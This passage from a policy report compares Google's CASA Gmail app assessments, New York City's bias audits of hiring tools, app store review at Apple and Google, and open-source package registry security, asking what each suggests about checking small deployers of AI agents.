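An app that earns nothing has no revenue to cover even a small fee. D'Mello closed several Drive apps when the price was about $500, writing that it was "no longer feasible" to pay that every year. In May 2026, Temple faced a fee of at least $675 for each of two small utilities and leaned towards paying for one (Temple 2026, *CASA Assessment*). Another developer in that thread advised looking for a narrower scope that would avoid the assessment. Cutting the fee by 95% seems to have saved small businesses but helped hobby projects much less, and hobby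 projects are more like the many small deployers of AI agents.

### The exemptions

Google exempts apps in testing, apps for one person or a few people the developer knows, and apps for use inside one organisation. An unverified app can also take on up to 100 users, each of whom has to click past a warning. The cap applies over the whole life of the project and nobody can reset it, according to Google's *Frequently Asked Questions*. But Google raised the limit to 200 for one of the unassessed apps after GMass's developer complained about how Google counted its users.

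Organisations can make their own exceptions. According to Google's *Authorize unverified third-party apps*, staff can install an unverified app, even one with more than 100 users, if an administrator marks it as trusted. A large company may have someone who can assess the app first.

It is less clear whether apps that keep all data on the user's device need an assessment. Wen's announcement exempted them from the full assessment, and Google's current rule still depends on whether data passes through a server. But *What happened to Local App Gmail API access?* (loknload, March 2026) reported that Google's security team had demanded an assessment for an iPhone app of this kind.

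The user limit spares experimental apps the burden of an assessment and caps the number of mailboxes that one bad app can open, but it doesn't cap the total across all apps. A thousand unassessed apps with 50 users each would expose 50,000 mailboxes. Those mailboxes also contain messages from people who never agreed to give the apps access, so the number of people affected is much larger than the number of users.

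### What the cheaper check misses

The requirements that the Alliance dropped in 2023 included three on backdoors and other malicious code. Its working group wrote that finding such code would take a line-by-line review, and that even this couldn't guarantee there was none. The Alliance also dropped a requirement on privacy policies and terms of service, which it considered a matter for lawyers. Both decisions are reasonable for a cheap technical test. But the 2018 scandal was about what companies did with mail they had permission to read, and a scan can't detect whether a developer sells that mail. Google's staff review how a developer says it will use the data, but they largely take the developer's word for it.

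The small Gmail service inbox.dog is the best example of what a scan can miss. It paid about $550 for an assessment under the older tier that corresponds to AL1, according to its *Passing Google's CASA Tier 2 Audit for Gmail OAuth*. The scan scored the service 9.7 out of 10 and reported ten minor findings, most of them about missing web headers. The developers then reviewed their own code and found 28 other problems. One could have let an attacker steal the codes used to obtain a user's token. Another was that the service had no way to delete some user data, although Google says the assessment verifies that apps can delete user data.

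GMass's human testers found a critical SQL injection flaw on their first day, while inbox.dog's scan missed serious flaws. Two apps are too few for a fair comparison, and an automated scan can often find SQL injection too. The Alliance has also since revised CASA, which now has specific test cases for each requirement. Even so, the inbox.dog case shows that an app could pass with a flaw in the part that protects its tokens.

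In August 2025 attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, a marketing chat tool, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). A 2026 breach involved a company that sold AI agents. Context AI's office suite let agents act in users' other applications. According to the company's *Security Update* (2026), attackers broke into its cloud account and probably stole some users' tokens. They appear to have used one to enter the Google Workspace of Vercel, a web hosting company, where an employee had signed up for the suite with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. The compromise may have affected hundreds of users at many organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool*.

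It is unclear whether either app had passed an assessment, so these breaches aren't evidence for or against CASA. They are relevant to the difference between assessment levels, because the attackers reached Context AI's tokens through its cloud account, and under the older system only the top tier included a review of the developer's cloud set-up.

There appears to be no public study of whether assessed apps have fewer breaches. Google could probably run one, because it knows which apps have passed and which tokens thieves have used. It could compare apps just below the 100-user limit with apps just above it, since the two groups are presumably similar. The Alliance launched a public directory in May 2026, but it listed 45 mobile apps certified under a separate scheme, so it cannot be used to count the apps that passed CASA.

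Apps do not always seem to follow the rule about narrow access. Li and colleagues examined 62 apps from Google's Workspace Marketplace and judged that 50 asked for more data than they needed. The figure is approximate because they inferred each app's needs from its description, and not all of the apps needed restricted scopes. Google's scopes are also partly at fault. An app that wants only flight confirmations has to request access to every message because Gmail offers nothing narrower. Narrower scopes would reduce the damage from a stolen token without charging developers a fee. Ivings suggested something similar to The Register in 2019.

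### A hobbyist's agent

Suppose the owner of the lamp shop installs OpenClaw at home and connects it to the shop's Gmail account. The owner registers a project with Google, becomes its only user and clicks past the warning. This is personal use, so Google requires no assessment. If the shop pays for Google Workspace, the owner can instead mark the agent as internal. This may need approval from an administrator, who is the owner in a shop with one employee.

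Google counts users separately for each project, so if a million people each connected their own agent, they would have a million exempt projects. The count also leaves out customers whose addresses and complaints are in a shop's mailbox. An agent using a browser where its owner is already logged in wouldn't need a token.

The rule does apply to a company that hosts agents for the public and reads their owners' Gmail through its servers. With 1,000 customers, even the $5,400 assessment would cost $5.40 per customer a year. An owner can also connect through a go-between that has already passed the assessment. Truto sells such a service and advertises that its customers need no verification of their own (Raman, *Our Google OAuth app is live and CASA Tier 2 certified*). Another, inbox.dog, charges 10 cents per connection.

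Like Lovable's certificate, those assessments cover only the provider's own systems, not the owner's instructions or refund limit. CASA also isn't designed to test for prompt injection, and the Alliance was still developing its assessment for AI software in May 2026.

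## New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring tools

Google can enforce its assessments because every app needs Google's permission to access a mailbox. A government that orders an audit usually has no such control point. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for race and sex bias within the past year. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), it was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial software. Few employers have published an audit since enforcement began in July 2023, and the number who should have is unknown.

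### What an employer has to do

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, rank or classify people who apply for a job or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) contains the detailed definitions. A tool is in scope only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. A tool used this way for early screening is covered even if a manager makes the final choice.

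The employer must publish a summary of the latest audit in the jobs section of its website. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least 10 business days before using it. The notice has to explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

An auditor is independent if they had no part in developing, selling or using the tool, don't work for the employer or the vendor during the audit, and have no significant financial interest in either. The city keeps no list of approved auditors, according to DCWP's guide to the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The client still pays the auditor, so the conflict of interest described for AIUC-1 remains.

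New York City's *Local Law 144* sets a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation. The city's penalty schedule lists the usual fines as $375 for the first violation, $1,350 for the second, and $1,500 for each one after that. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe about $546,000, while one caught for a single day would owe $375.

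### Selection rates and impact ratios

The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor works out what share of each group the tool selected and compares it with the share for the most selected group:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the impact ratio for women is 40/50, or 0.8. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for each race and ethnicity, and for each combination of these with sex, but may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

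US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a convention known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies once it publishes the figure and gives notice, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

Auditors often don't know the race or sex of many applicants, and the city forbids them to guess. In one of DCWP's worked examples, the tool selected 555 of 1,181 women, so women's selection rate was 0.98 times men's. The tool also assessed another 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. If all 250 were women, that ratio would fall to 0.81 if the tool had rejected them all and rise to 1.17 if it had selected them all.

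Gerchick and colleagues did the same calculation for real audits, 83% of which lacked data on some applicants. In the audits that reported how many applicants had missing data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This figure assumes that those applicants all belong to one group, which the researchers accept is unlikely. When they assumed the same mix of groups as among the other applicants, the figure dropped to 28%.

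### Sharing an audit through the vendor

A shop that hires one person a year cannot produce a meaningful ratio. If five men and five women apply and the tool picks three men and two women, the ratio for women is 0.67, but picking one more woman would raise it to 1.0.

The rules let such an employer rely on an audit that uses other employers' data. The tool's vendor can hire an independent auditor and collect records from its customers for a pooled audit. An employer new to the tool can rely on that audit, but one that has already used the tool can do so only if it gave the auditor its own records. If there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data. The employer, not the vendor, is always responsible for making sure the audit is done, and DCWP's guide lists no exemption for small firms.

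Pooling could make a compulsory audit affordable for even the smallest employer. If we assume that an audit costs $20,000 and 500 customers split the bill equally, each pays $40. A small employer would still have to publish the summary and send the notices, but it wouldn't have to find an auditor or understand the statistics.

The weakness is that a pooled audit reveals very little about the shop. DCWP's example pools 2,571 applicants, and ten more from the shop would be about 0.4% of the total. Even a serious problem at one employer can disappear in the average, as in this invented case:

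| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 450 of 900 | 450 of 900 | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.40 |
| Pooled | 500 of 1,000 | 470 of 1,000 | 0.94 |

Employer B could publish the 0.94. Differences like this are plausible because employers choose their own cut-off scores, and the employers in a pool may be hiring for quite different jobs. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data, if any, had gone into the audit it posted. The pooled audit checks the tool but leaves out most of what the deployer controls. Lovable's certificate has the same limitation for the apps its customers build.

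Several large companies, including JetBlue and Pfizer, posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to contain results from the same analyses. The pooling rules may allow this, but a job applicant who reads one of these audits would have no way of knowing whether other companies had posted the same results.

Test data can be worse. About 16% of the reports used it, and DCWP has set no standard for it. Some auditors gave imaginary applicants random scores, which favour nobody, so their audits will tend to find little bias whatever the real tool does.

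### How many employers have published one

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices as a job applicant might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Among the 267 advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

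The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, plus leading providers of internships. It also included employers that an earlier search had found with audits, so the 5% rate is probably higher than among employers in general. On the other hand, the students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sends by email.

A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. The employer might not use such a tool, or might give its score too little weight to be in scope. It might be waiting for an auditor, or have posted the audit somewhere obscure. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One said it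 had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City. That is an effect of the law, but it does not necessarily mean less discrimination.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, spending hundreds of hours up to November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, posted by 31 organisations. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500 had one, although more than 98% of those companies reportedly use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law. But the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, even though the employers behind all 25 had already accepted that they needed an audit.

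Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a federal regulator or an applicant who sues, and a lawyer may well think a city fine is the smaller risk. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, and auditors in a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Bad results do get published, though. In the larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. (The two findings are compatible, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios.)

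Nearly all of this evidence concerns large employers, which have lawyers and compliance staff. Compliance among small employers is probably even lower, but nobody seems to have measured it.

### What the city's reviewers missed

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement of the law in its first two years. The review concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the state's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. DCWP's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

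Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential problems included poor data, weak methods and auditors who may not have been independent. Their firm, DCI, sells these audits and produced the HireVue audits with matching results. They also explain that the 32 names came from Cornell's and the American Civil Liberties Union's published lists of companies with audits. The comparison therefore covered only employers that had at least tried to comply, and excluded any that had published nothing.

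DCWP relied on complaints to find the others. The state's auditors tested this by calling 311, the city's helpline, and 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. In June 2025, the commissioner at the time had told the City Council that DCWP had received few complaints and would keep to an "education-first approach" (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The commissioner also said that DCWP was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law.

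A better helpline would not have solved the problem. DCWP asks people who complain for the tool's name and type and a description of any notice they received. Applicants who received no notice usually don't know that a tool was involved, so the worst violations are the least likely to produce a complaint.

DCWP accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints and closer reviews of audits. But it declined to look for violations beyond those that people report, citing limited resources, and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance because the agency had hardly looked for violations. It is also unclear whether DCWP may investigate on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues say the law gives it no power to do so, while Timko and Schmidt report the comptroller's view that proactive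 enforcement is allowed.

Enforcement may become stricter. DCWP's new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has more money and staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. But when Cunningham and Witt (2026) reviewed state and local rules on AI at work in August 2026, the New York City development they reported was still the comptroller's audit. There appears to be no public case yet of the city fining a named employer under this law.

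### Finding deployers who do not come forward

The maximum fine would deter most employers if they were likely to pay it. If one non-compliant employer in a thousand paid the full $546,000 in a given year, ignoring the law would cost an average of $546 that year, which is probably less than the price of a separate audit.

To raise that chance, the city would need to know which employers use the tools. The vendors know, but Wright and colleagues point out that the city has no power over vendors based elsewhere. Even a full customer list wouldn't show which employers are breaking the law, because whether the law applies to an employer depends on how much weight it gives the tool's score. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result. A vendor's list of New York customers would then be close to a list of the employers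 that need an audit.

Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers file their audits with the enforcement agency, which would publish them on one website. This would save researchers hundreds of hours and reveal which employers file one year and stop the next. It would do less about employers that never file, because those that ignore the audit requirement can also ignore the filing requirement.

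Small deployers of AI agents would be harder to find than employers. A company that is hiring has to advertise, so an inspector can start with the job listings. The owner of the lamp shop doesn't have to disclose that an agent answers the mail, and a customer who is wrongly refused a refund may assume the owner made the decision. Meta knows the shop is a deployer if the shop rents its agent from Meta, but if the owner installed OpenClaw at home, the shop may not be on any list.

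## App store review at Apple and Google

Apple and Google know every app in their stores because developers must submit an app before it can be listed, whereas New York City has no list of the employers that use hiring tools. In 2025 Apple reviewed more than 9 million submissions with perhaps 600 people, and most developers paid very little for the review. Hobbyists go through the same process as large companies, so app stores are good evidence of how thorough a check can be when it must cover everyone.

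### From enrolment to removal

Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple over the App Store's rules and commissions, and the trial produced the fullest public account of how review works. A developer registers with Apple, pays a $99 fee and signs each app with a digital certificate so that Apple can trace malware to an account, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Rule 52 Order After Trial on the Merits* (2021). This step checks the developer, not the app, but it keeps some people out. In 2025 Apple rejected more than 138,000 enrolments and closed 193,000 developer accounts over fraud concerns, according to its *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026).

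The developer then completes paperwork, much of which is self-assessment. This involves writing the app's store page, linking to a privacy policy and answering questions that determine the age rating. Apple's *Third Report on Risk Assessment and Risk Mitigation Measures* (2025) says those answers must take account of any AI assistant or chatbot in the app.

The first tests of the app itself are automatic. Software compares it with known malware and checks whether it copies another app or uses system functions that Apple reserves for itself. Some of Apple's tools also run the app and analyse its behaviour.

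A person then checks that the app works as described and needs the access it requests. PC Gamer's *Apple employs 500 people to check every single App Store submission manually* gives Apple's example of a calculator that asks to use the camera. A person would immediately find that suspicious, but software might not flag it.

If the reviewer rejects the app, the developer can fix it and resubmit, or appeal. Once an app is on sale, Apple's software keeps checking it for malware and changes in what it does, and scans customer reviews for complaints. Apple's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025), a filing under the EU's Digital Services Act, says a person always makes the decision to remove an app.

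Google Play, the main store for Android phones, also combines software with human reviewers. Google says it runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes and repeats checks afterwards. The number doesn't measure how thorough the checks are, because a single check may be as simple as looking for a broken link.

### What the stores rejected in 2025

Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* reports that Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions and rejected 2,093,244 of them (23%). One submission can break several rules, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

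| Section of Apple's rules | Rejections | Share of rejected submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 1,354,418 | 65% |
| Legal, including privacy | 495,673 | 24% |
| Design, including copycats and spam | 415,532 | 20% |
| Business | 283,820 | 14% |
| Safety | 151,159 | 7% |

The performance section covers unfinished apps, inaccurate descriptions and technical requirements. Most rejections are therefore at least partly about quality, which customers care about, but they are weak evidence of how well Apple catches dangerous apps.

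The rejection rate used to be higher, at 33% to 35% between 2017 and 2019 and close to 40% in 2020, according to MacRumors' *Apple Rejected Approximately 35% of Apps Submitted to App Store* (2021). Developers may have become better at following the rules, or reviewers may have become more lenient. The court pointed out that the error rate can't be inferred from the rejection rate, because reviewers can approve or reject apps for good or bad reasons.

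Apple also removed 166,899 apps that it had already approved. It cited fraud for 90,608 of them and removed another 72,271 in a clean-up of outdated apps. The fraud removals equal about 4% of the 2.17 million apps in the store. Some of those apps may not have been fraudulent when Apple reviewed them. Apple says it removed nearly 59,000 apps in 2025 for a "bait-and-switch", in which developers change an app, such as a puzzle or calculator, after approval to commit financial fraud.

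These figures can't be turned into a detection rate. An app that Apple rejects three times counts as three rejections, while a removed app counts once, and nobody knows how much fraud is still in the store.

Google reports that it stopped more than 1.75 million apps that broke its policies from reaching Google Play in 2025, and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts. It also prevented over 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to sensitive data. Google doesn't report total submissions, so its rejection rate can't be compared with Apple's.

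### Seven minutes per submission

Apple told the court that it had close to 500 reviewers. At that staffing level, each reviewer would have handled about 70 submissions per working day in 2025, or one every seven minutes. But the staffing figure is at least five years old.

Apple's EU filings put its moderation staff at 596 in mid-2025. PPC Land's *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions* reports that the number had risen to 687 by 30 June 2026. 9to5Mac's *App Store sees 84% surge in new apps* cites Apple's figure of more than 200,000 submissions a week in 2026.

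| Period | Submissions a week | Staff | Minutes per submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | 100,000 | 500 | 12 |
| 2025, with the old staffing figure | 175,000 | 500 | 7 |
| 2025, with the EU figure | 175,000 | 596 | 8 |
| First half of 2026 | 200,000 | 687 | 8 |

The table assumes a 40-hour week spent entirely on reviews. If reviewers work 1,600 hours a year, as assumed above for auditors, the seven minutes become about five. The EU figures are an imperfect count of reviewers because they include people who handle advertisements, fraud and copyright disputes, and may exclude people who only review apps before publication.

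An average also obscures a big difference between new apps and updates. Apple rejected more than 1.2 million new apps in 2025. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that about 600,000 reached the store, according to The Star's *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026). That suggests roughly 1.8 million submissions of new apps and 7.3 million updates. If each update took five minutes to review, 596 people would have about 21 minutes for each new app, which is long enough to try the main features of a simple app but not to read its code.

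Former Apple employees told the Wall Street Journal that several hundred reviewers worked long hours with daily app quotas, and that the rushed work made problems hard to spot, according to *Is Apple skimping on its app review team?* (2024).

At Apple, a person reviews every submission, across more than 2 million apps. Auditing that many agents for 40 hours each would take about 54,000 auditors. Apple needs far fewer reviewers, almost entirely because each app gets so little time.

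### The surge in AI-written apps

People with no programming experience can now create working software by describing it to an AI tool, a practice known as vibe coding. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose by 30% in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 it was 235,800, up 84% on a year earlier, according to The Information, and the total for the first half of the year was about 560,000. Apple therefore has many more apps to review, although downloads grew by only 2% in that half-year.

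The Star describes one of the new developers, Marco Pérez, a software engineer in Chicago who had never made a mobile app before. Pérez's first app took seven weeks and made about $500 in profit. The second took about a week and made about $3,000. One laboratory charges $675 for Google's cheapest Gmail assessment, which is more than the first app's profit.

Developers say the surge in submissions has slowed reviews. *App Store Submissions Have Surged 84%* (Small, 2026) reports that approval times had grown from 24 hours to as many as 30 days. Apple denies that reviews are taking longer, and says it processes 90% of submissions within 48 hours and takes 1.5 days on average.

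Both accounts could be accurate, since 10% of 200,000 weekly submissions is 20,000, and those may take longer than two days. But Apple's own figures suggest some slowdown. During the Epic case, Apple claimed to complete 96% of reviews within 24 hours. If that were still true, the average could be 1.5 days only if the remaining 4% took about two weeks or more. Apple may have measured the two figures differently.

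Some developers also complain about the quality of reviews. One wrote on Apple's forum, in *What is happening with the Apple App Review process?*, that their company could see what reviewers did inside its app and that its junior testers were more careful. This is one frustrated developer's account, but it is consistent with the time reviewers have for each app.

The court found in 2021 that Apple had been slow to adopt automated tools or hire more reviewers. Apple now uses AI to recognise malicious patterns, compare apps and flag suspicious changes in updates, while a person still reviews every submission. Google has added its generative AI models to its review process. If the software directs reviewers to the right part of an app, a reviewer could accomplish more in eight minutes than one could in 12 minutes in 2019. Neither company has published evidence that would show whether this is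 happening.

Shopify, whose software runs online shops, admitted that its app review had fallen behind a surge in submissions. In its *App Store review updates*, it introduced an AI check that developers run on their own code before submitting it. The check takes two minutes and catches obvious faults. This saves reviewers time on honest mistakes, but a dishonest developer can ignore the result.

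Hiring more reviewers may not help much either. Pixel Envy's *The Mythical App Store Reviewer Month* quotes the developer Jeff Johnson, who argues that good curation can't be measured by the amount of labour available. His argument is probably right for fraud that begins only after approval, since no reviewer could have seen it, but it is less convincing for faults that a reviewer could have found with another ten minutes.

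### Code that arrives after review

Review is useful only if the app on a customer's phone is the one the reviewer saw. Apple's contract therefore requires developers to submit every update for review, and the version of the contract in force during the Epic case barred apps from downloading executable code. Apps could download interpreted code, which another program reads and runs, but only if that code didn't change the app's main purpose, create a store for other code or bypass the phone's security.

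In March 2026 Apple blocked updates to two vibe coding apps, Replit and Vibecode, unless they made changes. According to MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* (2026), Apple said some of the apps' features broke long-standing rules against running code that changes an app's own functions or those of other apps. Reviewers can't examine code that an app generates after they approve it, and The Next Web's *Vibe coding is flooding Apple’s App Store, and Apple is fighting back* calls such tools structurally incompatible with the review process because they generate and run new code whenever a user asks.

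AI agents have the same problem. If the lamp shop's agent writes a short program to match refunds to orders, no reviewer will have seen that program. If the owner can also add skills from a catalogue inside the app, the catalogue starts to look like a store for other code.

Yet an agent can also change without downloading any code to the phone, for example when the provider switches models or the owner raises the refund limit. The app may do little more than send messages to an agent that runs elsewhere. Such an app could comply fully with the rule while everything that might harm the shop's customers happens outside Apple's view. Similarly, Apple acknowledges in its EU risk assessment that it cannot monitor offensive or defamatory material inside apps. It instead requires developers to give users a way to report such material.

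### What review misses

Apple's former head of app review testified that the error rate was around 15% in 2015. The court called this "relatively small", though the same rate at 2025 volumes would mean almost 1.4 million wrong decisions. The figure is old, and it is unclear how many errors were bad apps approved and how many were good apps rejected. The court also found that Apple had limited ability to stop "Jekyll and Hyde" apps, which change their behaviour after review. Apple's tools for analysing running apps may have improved that ability since.

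The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that two non-profit groups had also found hundreds of iPhone apps with unsuitable age ratings for children. These ratings start with the developer's own answers, and correcting them depends on a reviewer noticing that the answers don't match the app.

Review mistakes can reach many people before anyone corrects them. Apple's EU filing for the first half of 2026 lists almost 260 million downloads of apps that Apple removed during the period. The removals include outdated apps, so not all of the removed apps were necessarily harmful.

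Some of the best evidence for human review concerns deception. Epic argued that a phone's operating system already blocks most malware by limiting what each app can do. The court accepted that these limits matter but found that criminals often trick users into granting access, for example with a fake dating app that asks for photos and then holds them for ransom. A reviewer who compares an app with its description can catch some of these tricks.

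Automated scanning alone has a mixed record. Apple scans Mac apps that developers distribute outside its store and "notarizes" those that pass. Users see a warning if they open an app that hasn't been notarized. An Apple executive testified that 110 instances of malware got through in 2020. We can't tell whether that is a lot without knowing how many malicious apps the scan blocked. The court gave little weight to the executive's wider claim that Macs had a malware problem compared with iPhones, because Apple had no equivalent iPhone data.

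Apple publishes no accuracy figures for its automated tools. According to PPC Land, Apple argues that error rates don't apply to the software because people make the final decisions. This argument is weak for tools that check apps already on sale, because staff can't decide on an app that the software failed to flag.

False alarms are equally hard to measure. Developers appealed against 26,305 removals in 2025, and Apple restored 423 apps, or 1.6%. But when users and developers in the EU challenged decisions about removals or reduced visibility in the first half of 2026, Apple fully or partly reversed 32% of them. The EU figure covers only 828 complaints and may include different kinds of content.

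The EU's Digital Services Act requires Apple to pay for a yearly independent audit of the App Store's compliance with the Act. Auditing one reviewer that handles 2 million apps is far cheaper than auditing each app, but the audit doesn't have to measure how many bad apps Apple approves.

### Identity checks outside the store

Android users can install apps from websites and other stores, and Google Play's reviewers don't check those apps. Google's software on the phone scans them as well as apps from Google Play. In 2025 it identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play. In 185 markets it also stops some apps downloaded through browsers and messaging services from being installed if the apps request permissions that fraudsters often abuse.

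Google is adding an identity check. It said it would open developer verification to all Android developers during 2026, including those who don't use its store, so that there is "a real, accountable identity behind every app". Students and hobbyists can use a lighter type of account to distribute apps to a limited number of devices without full verification. Like Google's exemption for small Gmail apps, this limits the damage one unchecked app can do, but not the total damage from all such apps.

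A verified identity makes it harder for a banned developer to return under another name, but it does nothing about an honest developer's mistakes, and most of the lamp shop's likely problems are mistakes. Verification also covers only the developer of an app, not the person who sets up an agent with it. An owner who runs OpenClaw on a home computer would not need a verified Android account.

### Apple's commercial interest in review

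An app store operator that decides which apps customers can have may be tempted to keep out its competitors. Epic relied on testimony from Phillip Shoemaker, the former head of Apple's app review, that Apple had used the review process "as a weapon against competitors". He said Apple had rejected Google Voice on a pretext because it feared the iPhone would turn into a Google phone.

The court found this evidence weak. Shoemaker had also acknowledged that Google Voice was among the first apps of its kind and that Apple didn't know how to respond to it. The court agreed with Apple that central control of distribution made iPhones more secure, mainly by stopping apps that trick their users. However, it found that Apple could review apps and then let developers distribute them elsewhere, so on its view, good review doesn't require the reviewer to be the only distributor.

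The dispute over vibe coding apps raises the same suspicion. Some of these apps help people build software for Apple's devices, and 9to5Mac notes that Apple recently added AI agents to Xcode, its own programming tool. Apple says it is applying long-standing rules and holds all apps to the same standards. The rules predate vibe coding and have a real security purpose, so the blocked updates alone don't prove a commercial motive. But an outsider can't easily tell a security decision from a commercial one when the same company makes both.

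### How commissions pay for review

Apple generally takes 30% of the price of apps and digital purchases, or 15% from smaller developers. Its EU terms from August 2026 set a standard rate of 26% and a 5% commission even on apps from other stores or the web, according to Revera's *Apple Overhauls App Store Terms for the EU*. CADE's *European digital groups urge Commission to reject Apple’s new App Store terms* reports that a coalition of developers, publishers and consumer groups has objected that the terms don't bring Apple into line with EU competition rules.

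The commission bears little relation to the cost of review. The court found that Apple had chosen 30% without analysing what the store cost to run, and accepted an estimate that the store's operating margin was over 75% in 2018 and 2019. If each of the 596 moderation staff costs Apple $100,000 a year, the total is about $60 million. Appfigures, another analytics firm, estimates that Apple collected $34.2 billion from in-app purchases in 2025, and the staff cost would be less than 0.2% of that. It would come to about $6.50 per submission, or $27 a year for each app in the store. These figures exclude the cost of the software.

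The $99 fee raises much less. If all 306,000 developers who joined in 2025 paid it, they contributed about $30 million, roughly half the assumed staff cost.

The court found that 83% of apps with at least one download were free in 2019, and that game developers appeared to subsidise most of the others. In one quarter of 2017, fewer than 0.5% of customer accounts generated 53.7% of the store's sales. Heavy spending by a small number of players therefore helps to pay for the review of free apps. A company that hosts agents and takes a share of their sales could fund checks in the same way, but an open-source project such as OpenClaw doesn't collect a commission on sales made by its users' agents.

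## Security checks on open-source packages

npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, receives about as many submissions as Apple's App Store. GitHub, which owns npm, puts the number at more than 30,000 a day, or roughly 210,000 a week. Nobody looks at them before they go live, and publishing open-source code there is free. The checks are mostly automatic, so they reach even a hobbyist with one project, but attackers have repeatedly got past them since September 2025.

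### Code from strangers

Programmers usually build much of an application from packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published for anyone to use. Packages often depend on other packages, so a programmer who picks ten can end up with hundreds. *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025) cites an industry estimate that smaller applications contain 180 components on average. The lamp shop's agent depends on packages too, and the owner has probably never heard of the people who wrote them.

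A registry stores packages for anyone to download. Sandworm counted 3.3 million packages on npm in 2023. PyPI, the equivalent for Python, had 736,344 in March 2026, more than twice as many as in 2021, according to piwheels' *PyPI stats 2026* (2026).

Registries let anyone publish immediately, partly because open-source projects have always worked that way and fixes for security flaws have to reach users quickly. Another reason is the cost of review. npm would need around 900 full-time reviewers if each submission took eight minutes, about the time Apple's reviewers have, and reading code properly takes longer than trying out an app. Apple can pay its reviewers from sales commissions, but free packages generate no commissions.

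### Who published the package

The first check is on the account of the maintainer, the person who looks after a package. Two-factor authentication requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone, but a fake login page can capture both. In July 2025 four PyPI maintainers logged in through such a page, and the attackers published two malicious releases of one package, according to Hopper (2026). Physical security keys resist phishing because they work only on the real site. Just over half of active users had a phishing-resistant method by the end of 2025, according to PyPI (2025).

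Secure accounts show only that the right person logged in. That person can still publish bad code, by mistake or on purpose.

Many maintainers use a service such as GitHub Actions to build packages from the project's source code and send them to the registry, rather than uploading them from their own computers. This service used to need a long-lived access token, which attackers could steal. With a newer system called trusted publishing, the registry verifies the build service's identity and issues a credential that soon expires. More than 50,000 PyPI projects use trusted publishing, and it accounted for over 20% of the files uploaded to PyPI in 2025.

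Trusted publishing fails if the registry misidentifies the project. In October 2026 researchers disclosed that npm had been checking a project's name but not its permanent ID, so a stranger could take over an abandoned name and publish under it. Rojas (2026) reports in *A 16-year-old default flipped off on July 8* that more than 1,500 packages were vulnerable and that GitHub has since tightened the rule.

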